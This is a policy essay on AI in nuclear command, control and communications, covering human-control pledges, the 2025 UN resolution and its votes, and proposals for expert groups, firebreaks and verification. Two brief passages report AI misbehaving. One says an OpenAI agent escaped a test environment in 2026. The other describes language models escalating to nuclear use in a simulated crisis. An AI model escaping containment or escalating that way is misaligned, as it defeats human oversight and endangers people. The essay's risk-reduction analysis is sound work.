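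No nuclear-armed government has said that it wants a machine to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but AI could summarise the situation for a president or predict how the other side will respond. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one fired from a submarine near the coast takes much less, so a leader might have only minutes to decide. Faster analysis could give the leader more time to think, but RSIS expects that quick outputs will shorten the time for deliberation and diplomacy, and that people under pressure will rely too heavily on advice that looks objective.

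Software could route a leader's launch order around jammed or destroyed links to the crews of submarines, bombers and missile silos. This is probably the least worrying use of AI in NC3, because a leader who trusts that an order will get through after an attack has less reason to give it beforehand. Automation can go further. In the 1980s Soviet engineers built Perimeter, a system that could send launch orders after an attack had killed the leadership, although by most accounts a small crew in a bunker still had to take the last step.

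### What a human launch decision leaves out

Suppose a warning program reports forty incoming missiles with 97% confidence. A second program uses that report to identify the country's missile silos as the targets. A third ranks immediate launch first among the president's options, because the silos would be destroyed in twelve minutes. An officer checks the output at each stage, finds nothing obviously wrong and passes it on. The president then decides to launch.

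A human made the decision, so the government kept any promise that one would. But everything the president knew about the attack came from the software. Its three outputs also looked like three separate pieces of evidence, although the second and third would be worthless if the first was wrong. The officers could have caught the error only with time and an independent source, such as a radar whose data the same software had not already interpreted.

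Leaders relied on machines to warn them of attack before those machines used AI. In June 1980, American displays showed hundreds and then thousands of incoming missiles. Officers dismissed the alarm because the sensors themselves showed nothing, and engineers later traced the error to a faulty computer chip. The cause of a trained model's error may be harder to find. A model that reads several sensors at once can also prevent officers from comparing the warning with the sensor data, which is how they caught the error in 1980.

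The danger also depends on a country's war plans. A government that intends to launch before enemy missiles land has to act on warning alone. One that would wait for explosions has no reason to fire on a false alarm, but it has to trust that enough of its weapons and communications will survive an attack. A pledge about who makes the decision does not show which plan a government has.

### Early studies

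Some of the first researchers on the subject worried more about weapons and sensors outside nuclear command and control than about the command systems themselves. In April 2018 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published a study by Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn on AI and the risk of nuclear war. They argued that AI might make it easier to find mobile missile launchers in satellite images. A country that relied on such launchers for its deterrent could then fear losing them in a surprise attack and feel pressure to use them early. It might feel that pressure even if the software did not work, as long as its generals believed it did.

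SIPRI held workshops in Europe, East Asia and South Asia and published the results in 2019 and 2020. Its researchers warned that governments might adopt unreliable systems too soon for fear of falling behind. Both institutes also took the possible benefits seriously, including better warning and better monitoring of arms control agreements.

The expert working groups gave diplomats a list of dangers, but governments chose the one that was easiest to state briefly. A promise to keep nuclear weapons under human control does not require any country to reveal how its warning system works. It also does not address the use of AI to find mobile missile launchers.

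### The promises of human control

Britain, France and the United States made the most detailed promise in July 2022, just before a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). They committed to maintaining human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" is important because it extends the promise to warning, assessment and planning. But the three governments did not publish a list of critical actions, and "involvement" could be read to include an officer who only reads a program's conclusion aloud to the president.

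The United States repeated the commitment in its Nuclear Posture Review that October and included it in the first version of its Political Declaration on military AI in February 2023. The revised declaration of November 2023 omitted the clause. The State Department was seeking endorsements at the time, mostly from countries without nuclear weapons, and the clause required no action from those countries but gave them a reason to argue. American policy did not change. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, who commanded the country's nuclear forces, said that AI would improve their decision-making but must never make the decisions. That December Congress added a policy statement to the annual defence act calling for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's orders, wording that covers the execution of orders more clearly than the early warning that precedes them.

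The blueprint from the Seoul summit in September 2024, which China did not endorse, repeated the 2022 wording. Two months later, on 16 November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed at a meeting in Lima that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government included the point in its own account of the meeting, but they did not sign a joint text. Officials from the two countries had met once on AI, in Geneva that May, also without a joint result.

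| Who made the promise | When | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, France and the United States | 2022, repeated in 2025 | All actions critical to informing and executing the decision |
| China and the United States | November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| India | 2025 and 2026 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| UN General Assembly | December 2025 | Command, control and communications systems as a whole |

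China's agreement in Lima suggests that something other than the principle itself kept it from endorsing the Seoul text, perhaps the wider wording, the forum or another part of the blueprint. The Lima sentence is narrower where the risk from AI is greatest, since the president in the example above could launch on the advice of three programs without violating it. Still, it was the first such statement that China had made jointly with the United States. Chinese strategy experts have warned against trusting AI too much, according to ORF.

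### What the General Assembly asked for

Mexico took the subject to the UN in 2025, beginning consultations in July and introducing a draft resolution in October. According to the UN General Assembly record, the other original sponsors were Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, none of which has nuclear weapons. On 1 December the Assembly adopted the text as resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The broader resolution on military AI received 167 votes the same day.

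In the first of four operative paragraphs in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly "demands" that human control and oversight be maintained over nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems, including those with AI, until countries have eliminated nuclear weapons. The verb is unusually strong, although the resolution is not binding. Because the paragraph refers to systems rather than to the launch decision, it covers warning and advice as well as launch. Read literally, it also covers a program that predicts when a cooling pump in a communications bunker will fail. The resolution does not explain what control or oversight would mean for any of these uses.

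The second paragraph urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that NC3 systems with AI will remain under human control and oversight and "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". It also urges them to put these policies into practice and, where security allows, voluntarily inform relevant forums about how they do so. This goes beyond a promise, because a government would have to describe some procedure. But the word "initiate" is ambiguous. Software that fires a missile clearly initiates a decision on use, and a false warning that leads officers to wake the president might too. If the clause does not cover such warnings, it adds little to the sentence from Lima. The term "nuclear-weapon States" is also uncertain, because in the NPT it means only the five recognised powers and excludes India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan.

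The third paragraph calls for common understandings, confidence-building measures and other steps, all within the mandates of existing disarmament bodies and treaty meetings. Mexico's delegate stressed that the draft created no new process and cost nothing, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025). That made the draft easier to vote for but left nobody in particular responsible for the work. The fourth paragraph only puts the subject on the provisional agenda of the Assembly's 2026 session, yet eight states opposed it in a separate vote, as Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) shows.

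The most disputed part of the preamble was a paragraph on the technical limits of AI. It warns that malfunction, intrusion and bias could lead to "hallucinations" (outputs that a model has made up) and ultimately to accidental nuclear use. The Assembly kept it by 104 votes to 7, with 47 abstentions. Switzerland voted for the resolution but abstained on this paragraph. Its delegate said the paragraph seemed to confuse general digital risks with AI-specific ones, and might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The 1980 chip failure supports the first point, since ordinary electronics can produce a false attack warning without any AI.

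### Why no nuclear-armed state voted in favour

Six nuclear-armed states voted against, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. The other three nuclear-armed states abstained. Most of the nuclear-armed states explained their positions in the First Committee, where delegates had debated the draft in October and November.

| State | Vote | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, France, United States | Against | The text did not sufficiently reflect the benefits of AI |
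| Russia | Against | Premature, based on undefined terms, and a matter mainly for nuclear-armed states |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | None listed |
| China | Abstained | Similar to the other nuclear-armed states' reasons, according to RSIS |
| India | Abstained | Some concepts needed more discussion, and the text should not stigmatise a whole technology |
| Pakistan | Abstained | The text left out risks beyond NC3 and differences between countries' practices |

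The three Western powers gave the resolution three sentences in France's *Explanation of vote after the vote* (2025), delivered on behalf of all three. They complained that it left out the benefits of AI, then repeated their 2022 promise almost word for word. This was the first time the second Trump administration had endorsed the promise at the General Assembly. The complaint has some merit, since the resolution mentions opportunities mainly for verifying disarmament and making it more transparent, and leaves out better early warning.

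But other countries had the same complaint and did not vote against the resolution. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Australia and Switzerland also wanted more about the benefits but voted in favour. Australia and Japan both rely on American nuclear protection, so alliance with a nuclear power does not explain the difference either. The Western powers may have been more concerned about the word "demands", or about a commitment that extended from critical actions to entire systems. RSIS suggests that they and Russia wanted to prevent even a non-binding text from creating expectations about their behaviour. The United States had also told the committee that it rejected UN efforts to control AI.

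Russia gave the fullest explanation. Its delegate argued that AI in nuclear systems could not be separated from strategic stability, the diplomatic term for the balance that keeps nuclear powers from striking first. He said such sensitive talks should take place primarily among states with nuclear weapons. He also complained that governments had no shared understanding of "artificial intelligence" or "human control", so they could each interpret any commitment differently.

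India also objected to undefined concepts, and Switzerland said that the text did not consider what human control requires in nuclear systems specifically, so the objection was more than a Russian excuse. But the resolution's third paragraph called for the kind of common understanding that Russia said was missing, and Russia voted against it. In Geneva, where diplomats produced a text on control over autonomous weapons ten months later, Russia insisted that each state should choose its own forms of control. A definition alone would probably not have changed its vote.

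Pakistan's objection about risks outside NC3 fits with what Geist and Lohn wrote in 2018. Pakistan's nuclear forces include mobile missiles, and an Indian program that could find them would worry Pakistani generals whether or not either country used AI for warning. Pakistan also argued that nuclear-armed states differ in how they run NC3 and how much they disclose about it. A small arsenal may depend on secrecy to survive, so explaining NC3 procedures is riskier for some countries than for others.

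Israel and North Korea are not listed among the countries that explained their votes on this text, though both explained other votes on nuclear weapons in the same debate. North Korea's delegate defended his country's possession of nuclear weapons and called it irreversible.

Egypt's delegate said that Mexico had made the draft much less ambitious during the negotiations in order to reach agreement, and that the nuclear-weapon states had rejected it anyway. He called for an urgent discussion, based on scientific evidence, that covered the whole life cycle of nuclear weapons. Zimbabwe agreed that the risks were real and not merely "possible", the word used in the draft's title.

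### Glossaries and closed meetings

Unofficial groups had been working on the problem of undefined terms for some years. Two participants in a dialogue could agree to a sentence requiring "human control" even if one took it to mean that an officer checks each satellite alarm and the other took it to mean only that the head of state gives the final order. Since 2019 the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track 2 dialogue on AI and national security, and its members have compiled a glossary of AI terms.

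A glossary lets the two sides see where their definitions differ. It does not oblige either side to adopt the stricter meaning, and people outside government cannot tell whether officials use it. American and Chinese experts had been discussing limits on military AI for five years before their presidents agreed on a sentence in Lima, which suggests that their work may have contributed. But official talks, pressure from Washington and the approaching end of Biden's term could each explain that sentence as well.

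The five recognised nuclear powers, known as the P5, have had their own forum since 2009. In 2015 they published a glossary of nuclear terms, coordinated by China, which has more than two hundred entries and predates the debate on AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The five meet behind closed doors. In January 2022 their leaders jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", but since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine the following month, they have met mostly at the level of officials and experts.

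The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the P5) had no joint statement on AI that Mexico could use in resolution 80/23. The resolution's preamble takes note of one promise by China and the United States and another by France and Britain, and it urges other states to make similar declarations. It cites nothing from Russia. Talks among the P5 would seem to meet Russia's demand for talks among nuclear powers, but they would leave out India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, which also have nuclear weapons.

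### After the resolution

The NPT review conference in spring 2026 was the first large treaty meeting that could have acted on the Assembly's request for common understandings. It ended in May without consensus (Jiji Press, 2026), the third review conference in a row, after those of 2015 and 2022, to produce no agreed final document. The parties therefore have not agreed to any wording on AI from the conference's drafts. Even agreed wording would not have committed India, Israel or Pakistan, which have never joined the treaty.

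India returned to the subject at the General Assembly on 19 October 2026. Manish Tewari, a member of parliament speaking for the delegation, said that AI in nuclear command and control "raises real questions" and that India supported the principle that humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times (2026). India had said nearly the same when it abstained a year earlier, although the newspaper called Tewari's statement a sharp warning. The main difference is that Tewari presented human decision-making as a principle, which could apply to other countries too, whereas the delegate in 2025 described what India would do.

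The promise barely constrains India at present. ORF sees little sign that India will automate its NC3 in the short to medium term, because political leaders keep close control over its nuclear weapons. India also has a no-first-use policy, which Tewari said it was prepared to turn into a multilateral legal arrangement. A country that waits for a nuclear attack before it responds depends less on early warning, and therefore on any AI that interprets the warning, than one that plans to launch while the missiles are still in the air. In this respect, a credible no-first-use policy might reduce the danger more than a statement about human control. Pakistan, however, has long doubted that India would keep to its policy in a war.

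Washington and Beijing announced a dialogue on AI in September 2026. It could take up warning, assessment and planning, which the Lima sentence leaves out, if both governments are willing. In November, Trump and Xi reportedly discussed human control over autonomous weapons, which is a separate matter from nuclear command. A satellite program that mistakes sunlight for missiles does not select or attack anything, so even a strict treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover it.

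## Whether an expert group could set rules for AI in nuclear command and control

Because a treaty on autonomous weapons would not cover warning software, several institutes want experts to address nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) separately. The institutes disagree mainly about which countries should take part and whether officials or independent experts should do the work.

### Who has proposed what

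The P5, the five recognised nuclear powers, already meet, so some proposals would add AI to their agenda. GCSP's *P5 Experts Roundtable* (2024) describes meetings of non-governmental experts from the five countries, run by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), a Swiss foundation, and the Strategic Foresight Group, an Indian think tank. According to GCSP's *High-level Roundtable on the Interface Between Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command* (2025), participants in a December 2024 meeting wanted the official P5 process to hand the subject to its new experts' track. That track could start with other ideas from the meeting, which included adding AI to the P5's nuclear glossary, agreeing on how to test AI for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), and writing joint guidelines against systems that might start a pre-emptive strike because a program had predicted an attack.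 The convenors stressed that participants had disagreed and that their summary was not a consensus document.

The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) calls on the P5 to adopt a common agenda that would also cover AI-generated assessments in warning systems. Most launch pledges leave these assessments out, so the proposal is more useful and probably harder for the P5 to accept.

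Talks could involve only the United States and China. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Daryl Kimball urged Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to open talks on nuclear risks and on rules for AI in nuclear weapons systems. Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group. He also wants the nuclear-armed states to hold technical talks on "firebreaks", automated barriers that stop AI from taking a step towards nuclear use without human approval. For example, engineers could give a warning program a one-way link to an officer's screen and no connection to the transmitters that carry launch orders. American and Chinese engineers could compare such designs without discussing targets.

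In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and reached outside computers. The European Leadership Network cites the incident as a reason for barriers that still work when the software misbehaves, though it does not claim the incident shows that a language model could break into nuclear command systems.

The most ambitious plan comes from Kimball (2026), whose speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* proposed a standing UN group of governmental experts. All nuclear-armed states would regularly report to the group on the AI tools in their command systems and the safeguards around them, and the group would consider further limits. His later article adds independent audits. The plan would require nine secretive governments to explain their command systems to outsiders, which none of them has offered to do.

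Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) at SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, are more cautious. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, they consider a dedicated forum unrealistic while nuclear-armed states distrust one another and differ so much in their use of military AI. They would start in existing meetings, such as the summits on responsible military AI and the Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament initiative, which includes states with and without nuclear weapons. The UN could study governments' views of the risks, and might later set up an expert group or an open-ended working group. Four months after the paper was published, the United States and China declined to endorse the text of the summit in A Coruña, so the summits now look like a weaker route.

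Unofficial groups have begun working on the question. The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, set up four working groups on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), according to its *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025). The groups cover competition between states, views from different countries, technical trends, and norms and governance. Their members include academics, technologists and people with operational experience, and a philanthropic fund supports the work. In July 2026 the Pugwash organisation brought twenty specialists in computing, physics, law and industry to Rome, according to its *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026). The participants concluded that experts had done enough broad studies and should move on to practical proposals.

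These groups agree on much, but they are not fully independent of one another. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, supported the Geneva roundtable of December 2024. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) describes a February 2026 meeting that the institute also helped organise. Governments looking for a broad expert consensus may partly be hearing from the same network several times.

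### Five differences from autonomous weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons, while 128 are parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The small number helps, because nine delegations could cover every nuclear command system in the world, and two or five could start without the rest. However, if nuclear-armed states stay away, other states cannot take their place. The mine treaty led dozens of countries to destroy their stockpiles even though the United States never joined, but a treaty on nuclear command and control among states without nuclear weapons would not change any launch system.

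Membership would also be hard to settle, even with only nine nuclear-armed states. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly join a group for states that do. India and Pakistan would expect the same standing as the P5, which many parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) would resent. The large consensus bodies include the most nuclear-armed states. All except North Korea are parties to the CCW, and all nine belong to the Conference on Disarmament, although that body has negotiated nothing since the test-ban treaty.

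Secrecy mostly hinders an expert group trying to set rules for nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). A company may show its newest drone at an arms fair, but a government that describes its warning system tells an adversary which sensor to blind and how many minutes its leader will have to respond. Countries also define NC3 differently. Su and colleagues report that in China the term refers mainly to the software and applications of command systems, whereas the American definition includes the infrastructure for warning, planning and managing forces. Two delegations could therefore both promise human control over NC3 but mean different things.

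Still, governments have published some information about nuclear command and control. India announced in 2003 that only a political council can authorise nuclear use and that a second council advises it. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists data on a missile launch among the conditions for a nuclear response. In March 2026 Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, told Congress that AI had become integral to his command's mission. SIPRI (2026) used official documents and technical and media reports to compare where China, India and the United States might apply human control. An expert group could start from such a comparison without asking anyone for secret information, though no government would have to confirm it.

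International humanitarian law (IHL) gave the Geneva delegations a common standard for autonomous weapons, but its rules on attack give little guidance on how often a warning program may be wrong. IHL applies to nuclear targeting, but governments disagree about whether any use of nuclear weapons could be lawful. A group that began with this question would probably not get to the software.

One advantage of the gap is that nobody can reply that IHL already solves the problem. Negotiators could borrow from agreements on preventing accidents instead. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to maintain and improve their own safeguards against accidental or unauthorised nuclear use. They also promised to notify each other immediately if their warning systems detected unidentified objects or signs of interference that could create a risk of nuclear war. A government could extend the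 second promise to cover a warning program that starts to behave strangely. Su and colleagues point to two further agreements between the same countries, on incidents at sea (1972) and on dangerous military activities (1989), which regulated how forces behaved without limiting what they owned.

Nobody can count software from outside, which hinders any agreement that depends on verification. Satellites can count missile silos. Kimball puts the United States and Russia at fewer than 800 strategic launchers each and China at about 550, including unfilled silos, and argues that other countries could check a freeze on these numbers remotely. But an engineer can install a new version of a warning program overnight without changing anything a satellite could photograph. Autonomous weapons are similarly hard to verify, but they leave wreckage and witnesses, while a nuclear warning program might run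 for thirty years without an event that anyone could investigate.

The Strategic Foresight Group's *Roundtable on AI-NC3 Interface* goes further and calls AI systems in general unpredictable, unreliable and unverifiable. That is too sweeping, because engineers can measure how often a particular model fails on particular data and inspect the wiring around it. But an outsider would not know whether the model and wiring they were shown were the ones in service.

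The main reason to hope that an expert group could set rules is that nuclear rivals share an interest in avoiding accidental war. A mistaken nuclear launch would probably bring retaliation on the country that made it, whereas the victims of an autonomous drone's mistake are usually another country's civilians. A government therefore has reason to follow a nuclear safety rule even if its rival cheats. In the 1960s the United States fitted many of its weapons with coded locks and let the Soviet Union know about the idea, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for the United States too. Su and colleagues suggest that countries which already cooperate on strategic matters could develop common methods for assessing AI risks in a similar spirit.

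This interest does not extend to every use of AI. Su and colleagues also mention an Australian, British and American project to test AI on sonar data to track Chinese submarines. If it worked well, China might fear for its ability to retaliate, even though no accident had occurred. Governments are likely to cooperate on preventing software failures while still competing over capabilities like this one.

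### How nuclear experts have worked around secrets

Scientists have some experience checking things they are not allowed to see. From 2007, British and Norwegian experts studied how inspectors from a country without nuclear weapons could confirm that another country was dismantling a warhead. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids the recognised nuclear powers to help others make nuclear weapons, so the inspectors must not learn the warhead's design. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, the Norwegians played the nuclear-armed country and the British the inspectors, which let both teams practise on a harmless object.

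The two teams built a device called an information barrier. It measures gamma rays from a closed container, compares them with an agreed standard for weapons-grade plutonium, and shows a green or red light. The inspectors never see the measurements, which might reveal details of the warhead. The inspectors worry that the host has rigged the device, and the host worries that the device secretly records data. One answer is to build several identical devices from simple parts and choose at random which to use and which to take apart.

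In December 2014 the US State Department and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, started a larger project, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification. About thirty countries have taken part, most of them without nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States joined, while China and Russia took part only as observers, during the first phase. The partnership divided the process of dismantling a warhead into fourteen steps and worked out what inspectors could check at each one. France and Germany ran an exercise at the Jülich research centre in September 2019. Inspectors checked a room before the hosts dismantled a mock warhead there behind closed doors, monitored what went in and out, and examined the containers afterwards.

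Two UN expert groups have also studied nuclear disarmament verification on paper. The first, a group of 25, reported by consensus in 2019, and the second did so in 2023. Russia and the United States took part in both, and agreed to the second report more than a year after the invasion of Ukraine. The experts could agree because they wrote about principles, such as protecting secret designs and giving inspectors enough confidence, and because no government had to admit inspectors. The second group also discussed a possible permanent body of scientific and technical experts.

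Some of these methods might work for AI. A nuclear-armed state could give inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of its warning program, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the code. Inspectors could later confirm that a given computer still ran the same version without reading the code. Pugwash suggests exploring restrictions on silent software updates, and a fingerprint could help enforce them. But inspectors would not learn whether the program worked well, or whether an unapproved program was running on another computer.

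Rules for AI in nuclear command and control are harder to verify than the dismantling of warheads. Weapons-grade plutonium has fixed physical properties, and inspectors can search a dismantling room for hidden material. Harmful software has no such signature, and a country's command network is spread across bunkers, aircraft, submarines and satellites. Even for warheads, the experts have worked almost entirely with mock-ups, and no treaty uses their methods on real warheads.

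An exercise would still be useful. A group of countries, with Norway again playing the nuclear power, could build a mock command centre in which a warning program feeds alarms to an officer and a separate system can send launch orders. Inspectors would have to establish that no order can leave the building unless the officer acts, and do so without learning how the warning program works. They would quickly learn which parts of the problem involve software and which involve doors, cables and keys.

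Another way to protect secrets is to leave the inspection to each government. Five organisations, including China's Grandview Institution, support national "fail-safe" measures in the European Leadership Network's *Support for Preventing the Accidental, Mistaken, or Unauthorized Use* (2026). In a fail-safe review, a government searches its own nuclear system for ways somebody could use a weapon by mistake or without permission. The United States began one in 2022. Governments could compare the questions they asked and keep the answers secret. This would provide only a little transparency, but a suspicious government might agree to roughly that much, and a review is useful to the country that holds it even if no other country does the same.

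### A scientific panel that needs no secrets

In 2024 Ireland and New Zealand proposed that the UN appoint an independent panel on the effects of nuclear war. The First Committee approved the proposal by 144 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions. Britain, France and Russia voted against, China voted in favour and the United States abstained. Britain argued that everybody already knew how devastating a nuclear war would be. The Secretary-General appointed 21 scientists in 2025, and they are due to report to the General Assembly in 2027 on how such a war would affect the climate, public health, farming and the world economy. The UN's previous study of this kind dates from the 1980s.

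The panel can work without the cooperation of any nuclear-armed state. Climate scientists have modelled for years an imaginary war in which India and Pakistan use a hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs. The research teams disagree about how much soot from burning cities would rise high enough to block sunlight, but they can debate this using public data, without seeing a war plan. The panel also does not negotiate, so the three governments that voted against it cannot veto its conclusions.

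A similar panel could study AI in nuclear crises. Su and colleagues cite an experiment by Rivera and colleagues (2024), in which language models ran eight imaginary countries in a simulated crisis. All five models tended to escalate, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. These models are now several generations old, and nobody has shown that a government would use one in this way. A panel could repeat the experiment with each new generation, which individual academics seldom have the money or time to do. It could also put officers in a mock warning centre and measure how often they accept a false alarm from software that has been right fifty times in a row.

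The UN's existing scientific panel on AI cannot address nuclear command and control because its mandate excludes military uses. The General Assembly could create a new panel by majority vote, but its members could not test any real command system, so any military could reply that its own software was different. The panel also could not write rules itself, though it might give negotiators numbers to put in them, such as how long officers need to check an alarm properly.

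### One rule in four kinds of group

Every government with nuclear weapons could probably say today that "no AI system may start a launch." An expert group working on that sentence would first have difficulty defining "AI system," "start" and "launch."

Participants in the Geneva roundtable distinguished neural networks, which learn from data, from programs that follow fixed instructions, and wanted to keep neural networks out of nuclear systems altogether. If a rule on "AI" covered only neural networks, engineers could still build a program with ten fixed instructions that fires missiles when certain sensors stop sending signals. The rule would be safer if it covered every automated system.

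The word "start" is harder to interpret. In a crisis, a leader might switch on a program and tell it to send the launch order if the capital is destroyed and nobody answers the telephone for ten minutes. A government might say that a human had already decided, because the leader activated the program and set the conditions. In September 2026, however, the Geneva group treated a weapon as autonomous if people set only the class of target. By the same logic, the leader has set parameters and the program starts the launch.

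A rule that covers only the decision to launch a nuclear weapon can be too narrow. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed torpedo that would steer itself across an ocean. A crew would launch it, but software would control it from then on. Su and colleagues suggest a separate ban on autonomous nuclear weapons, which might also have to cover drones and other vehicles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead.

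A tighter version might read, "No automated system may order or carry out the use of a nuclear weapon unless an authorised person has decided on that use after the events that prompted it." Britain would immediately ask how this applied to its submarines, because each prime minister writes sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. The prime minister writes the letters before the attack, but a commander would open one and act after it, so the practice is probably compatible with the rule. The drafters would need to know about such practices before they settled the wording, and some countries are less open about theirs than Britain is.

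| Kind of group | Who would define the rule | Who could block it | What the group could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open consensus group | All member states, working from a chair's draft | Any one of them | Published policies and national reports |
| P5 group | Officials from five governments | Any of the five | Whatever the governments tell or show one another |
| Scientific group | Specialists could define the tests, but governments would define the duty | The governments or officials who appoint it, by refusing a mandate or data | Mock systems and publicly available models |
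| Track 2 group | The participants | Nobody, but every government can ignore the result | Published information and its own mock systems |

In an open consensus group, Russia could repeat that governments have not defined AI or human control. A country that wants to abolish nuclear weapons could object that the sentence implies a human is allowed to start a launch. The chair would probably add that the rule does not make any use of nuclear weapons legitimate, and the nuclear powers would then ask for a sentence about deterrence. If the group did agree, its text would have more authority than any other, because eight or nine nuclear-armed states and many other states would have accepted it.

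A P5 group would start from a better position than two years ago. At the NPT review conference in 2026, according to Kimball, Russia said in its national report that human involvement and judgement play "a decisive role" in its nuclear affairs. The United States promised in its report to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. China, Britain and France had made their statements on human control earlier. All five have now endorsed some form of human control in writing, so a common sentence about launches seems possible.

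The P5 states would still have to agree on how permanent the rule is. In December 2024 Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's land-based nuclear missiles, said that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical" because his forces had not fully studied the technology. Su and colleagues quote this as a sign of Russian caution, but better technology might also remove his objection. The American and Chinese statements do not depend on how good the software is. A written P5 rule would be most valuable if it turned reluctance like Karakaev's into a lasting commitment.

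A scientific group could turn the rule into a test. It might feed 1,000 false alarms into a mock command system, some with corrupted data or broken links, and count the orders that leave without a person's decision. If none does, the specialists can work out how large the true failure rate p could still be. The chance of seeing no failure in 1,000 independent trials is

(1 − p)^1000

and this falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. In other words, a perfect score would still be consistent with one unauthorised order in roughly every 330 alarms, which is far too many. Even a million perfect trials would leave a possible rate of three in a million, and only for alarms like the ones in the test. The scientists would therefore probably recommend a physical gap between the warning program and the transmitter, because it does not depend on having imagined every possible failure.

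A Track 2 group could finish the definition first, because its members don't need their governments' permission. The participants in Geneva have already agreed in general that governments should never delegate decisions on nuclear use to AI. A Chinese or Russian academic can also find out privately which words would cause trouble at home. The participants could then give the P5 a draft that works through the cases of the submarine letters, the torpedo and the ten-minute telephone call. However, governments would not have to read it, and most such drafts have few readers.

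For this one rule, the P5 are the group most likely to adopt a text that changes what governments have promised. They would do better if they worked from a Track 2 draft and a scientific test. A rule on warning software would be much harder to agree on in all four kinds of group, because governments are already using or developing that software and expect an advantage from it.

### The dispute over a pledge that nobody can check

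The optimists' main argument, made by Pugwash, is that governments should agree early on core norms even though verification is difficult. One such norm is that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons. No government is known to have a system that would break this rule, so none would have to give one up. An engineer in a defence ministry who was asked to automate one more step could also cite the rule as an international commitment.

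A 1994 agreement suggests that rules for AI in nuclear command and control could be useful even if countries can't verify them. Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming their long-range missiles at each other's countries. Neither side could verify that the other had complied, and crews could restore the old targets within minutes. But the United States set its missiles so that one launched by accident would fall into the ocean, which made the world slightly safer whether or not Russia did the same, and cost almost nothing. A physical gap between warning software and launch systems would also be useful whether or not other countries adopted one, because the country that installs it gets most of the benefit.

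The weakness of this argument is that the rule would prohibit something nobody admits to wanting. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, by Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, warns that agreement on launches draws attention away from the risk of false confidence in the information leaders receive. Governments could sign the rule and treat the subject as closed. Optimists can answer that a first rule would give officials a reason to meet again, but the 1994 agreement did not lead to stricter limits on how quickly either side could launch.

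Sceptics have two arguments, and the simpler one is that governments can secretly break a promise that nobody can check. The Soviet Union kept its Perimeter system secret, even though an automatic launch system cannot deter an enemy who has not heard of it. One common explanation is that Perimeter was meant to reassure Soviet leaders, who could wait for proof of an attack if they knew that somebody or something would retaliate after their deaths. A government in that position might be tempted to cheat, and might even believe that cheating made war less likely.

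The other argument concerns deterrence. An adversary considering a surprise attack to kill a country's leaders has to worry about retaliation. If the country has publicly promised that no machine will launch its missiles, the adversary knows it has to stop only a limited number of people. A detailed description of the firebreaks might even show it where to strike. On this view, uncertainty about automation protects a country, and a small nuclear power needs that protection more than a large one.

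This is a serious objection to publishing details but a weaker one to the rule itself. A government can promise that a human will decide without saying who or where that human is. Britain's submarine commanders can retaliate after the destruction of London, and no adversary can be sure of finding them. A country that fears a surprise attack can therefore spread authority among more people. Each additional person could make a mistake or act without orders, but this approach does not require a machine to start a launch.

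Ambiguity is also dangerous in a crisis. An adversary that suspects automatic retaliation may try to disable the system first, and may mistake a harmless software failure for preparation for war. The European Leadership Network argues that nuclear-armed states share an interest in having more time to decide, and suggests ways to provide it, such as tested hotlines and notice of exercises with autonomous systems. These measures reveal little about who can launch which weapons, so sceptics have less reason to oppose them than a full account of NC3.

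### States without nuclear weapons

Most governments have no NC3, and a P5 group or an American-Chinese channel would leave them out. They object that they would suffer from a mistake they had no part in. Smoke from burning cities would reduce harvests even in countries that neither fought nor belonged to an alliance. Some nuclear powers have also promised to help non-nuclear states that are attacked or threatened with nuclear weapons. ORF objects that those states cannot judge what the promise is worth without knowing how far software shapes the decision.

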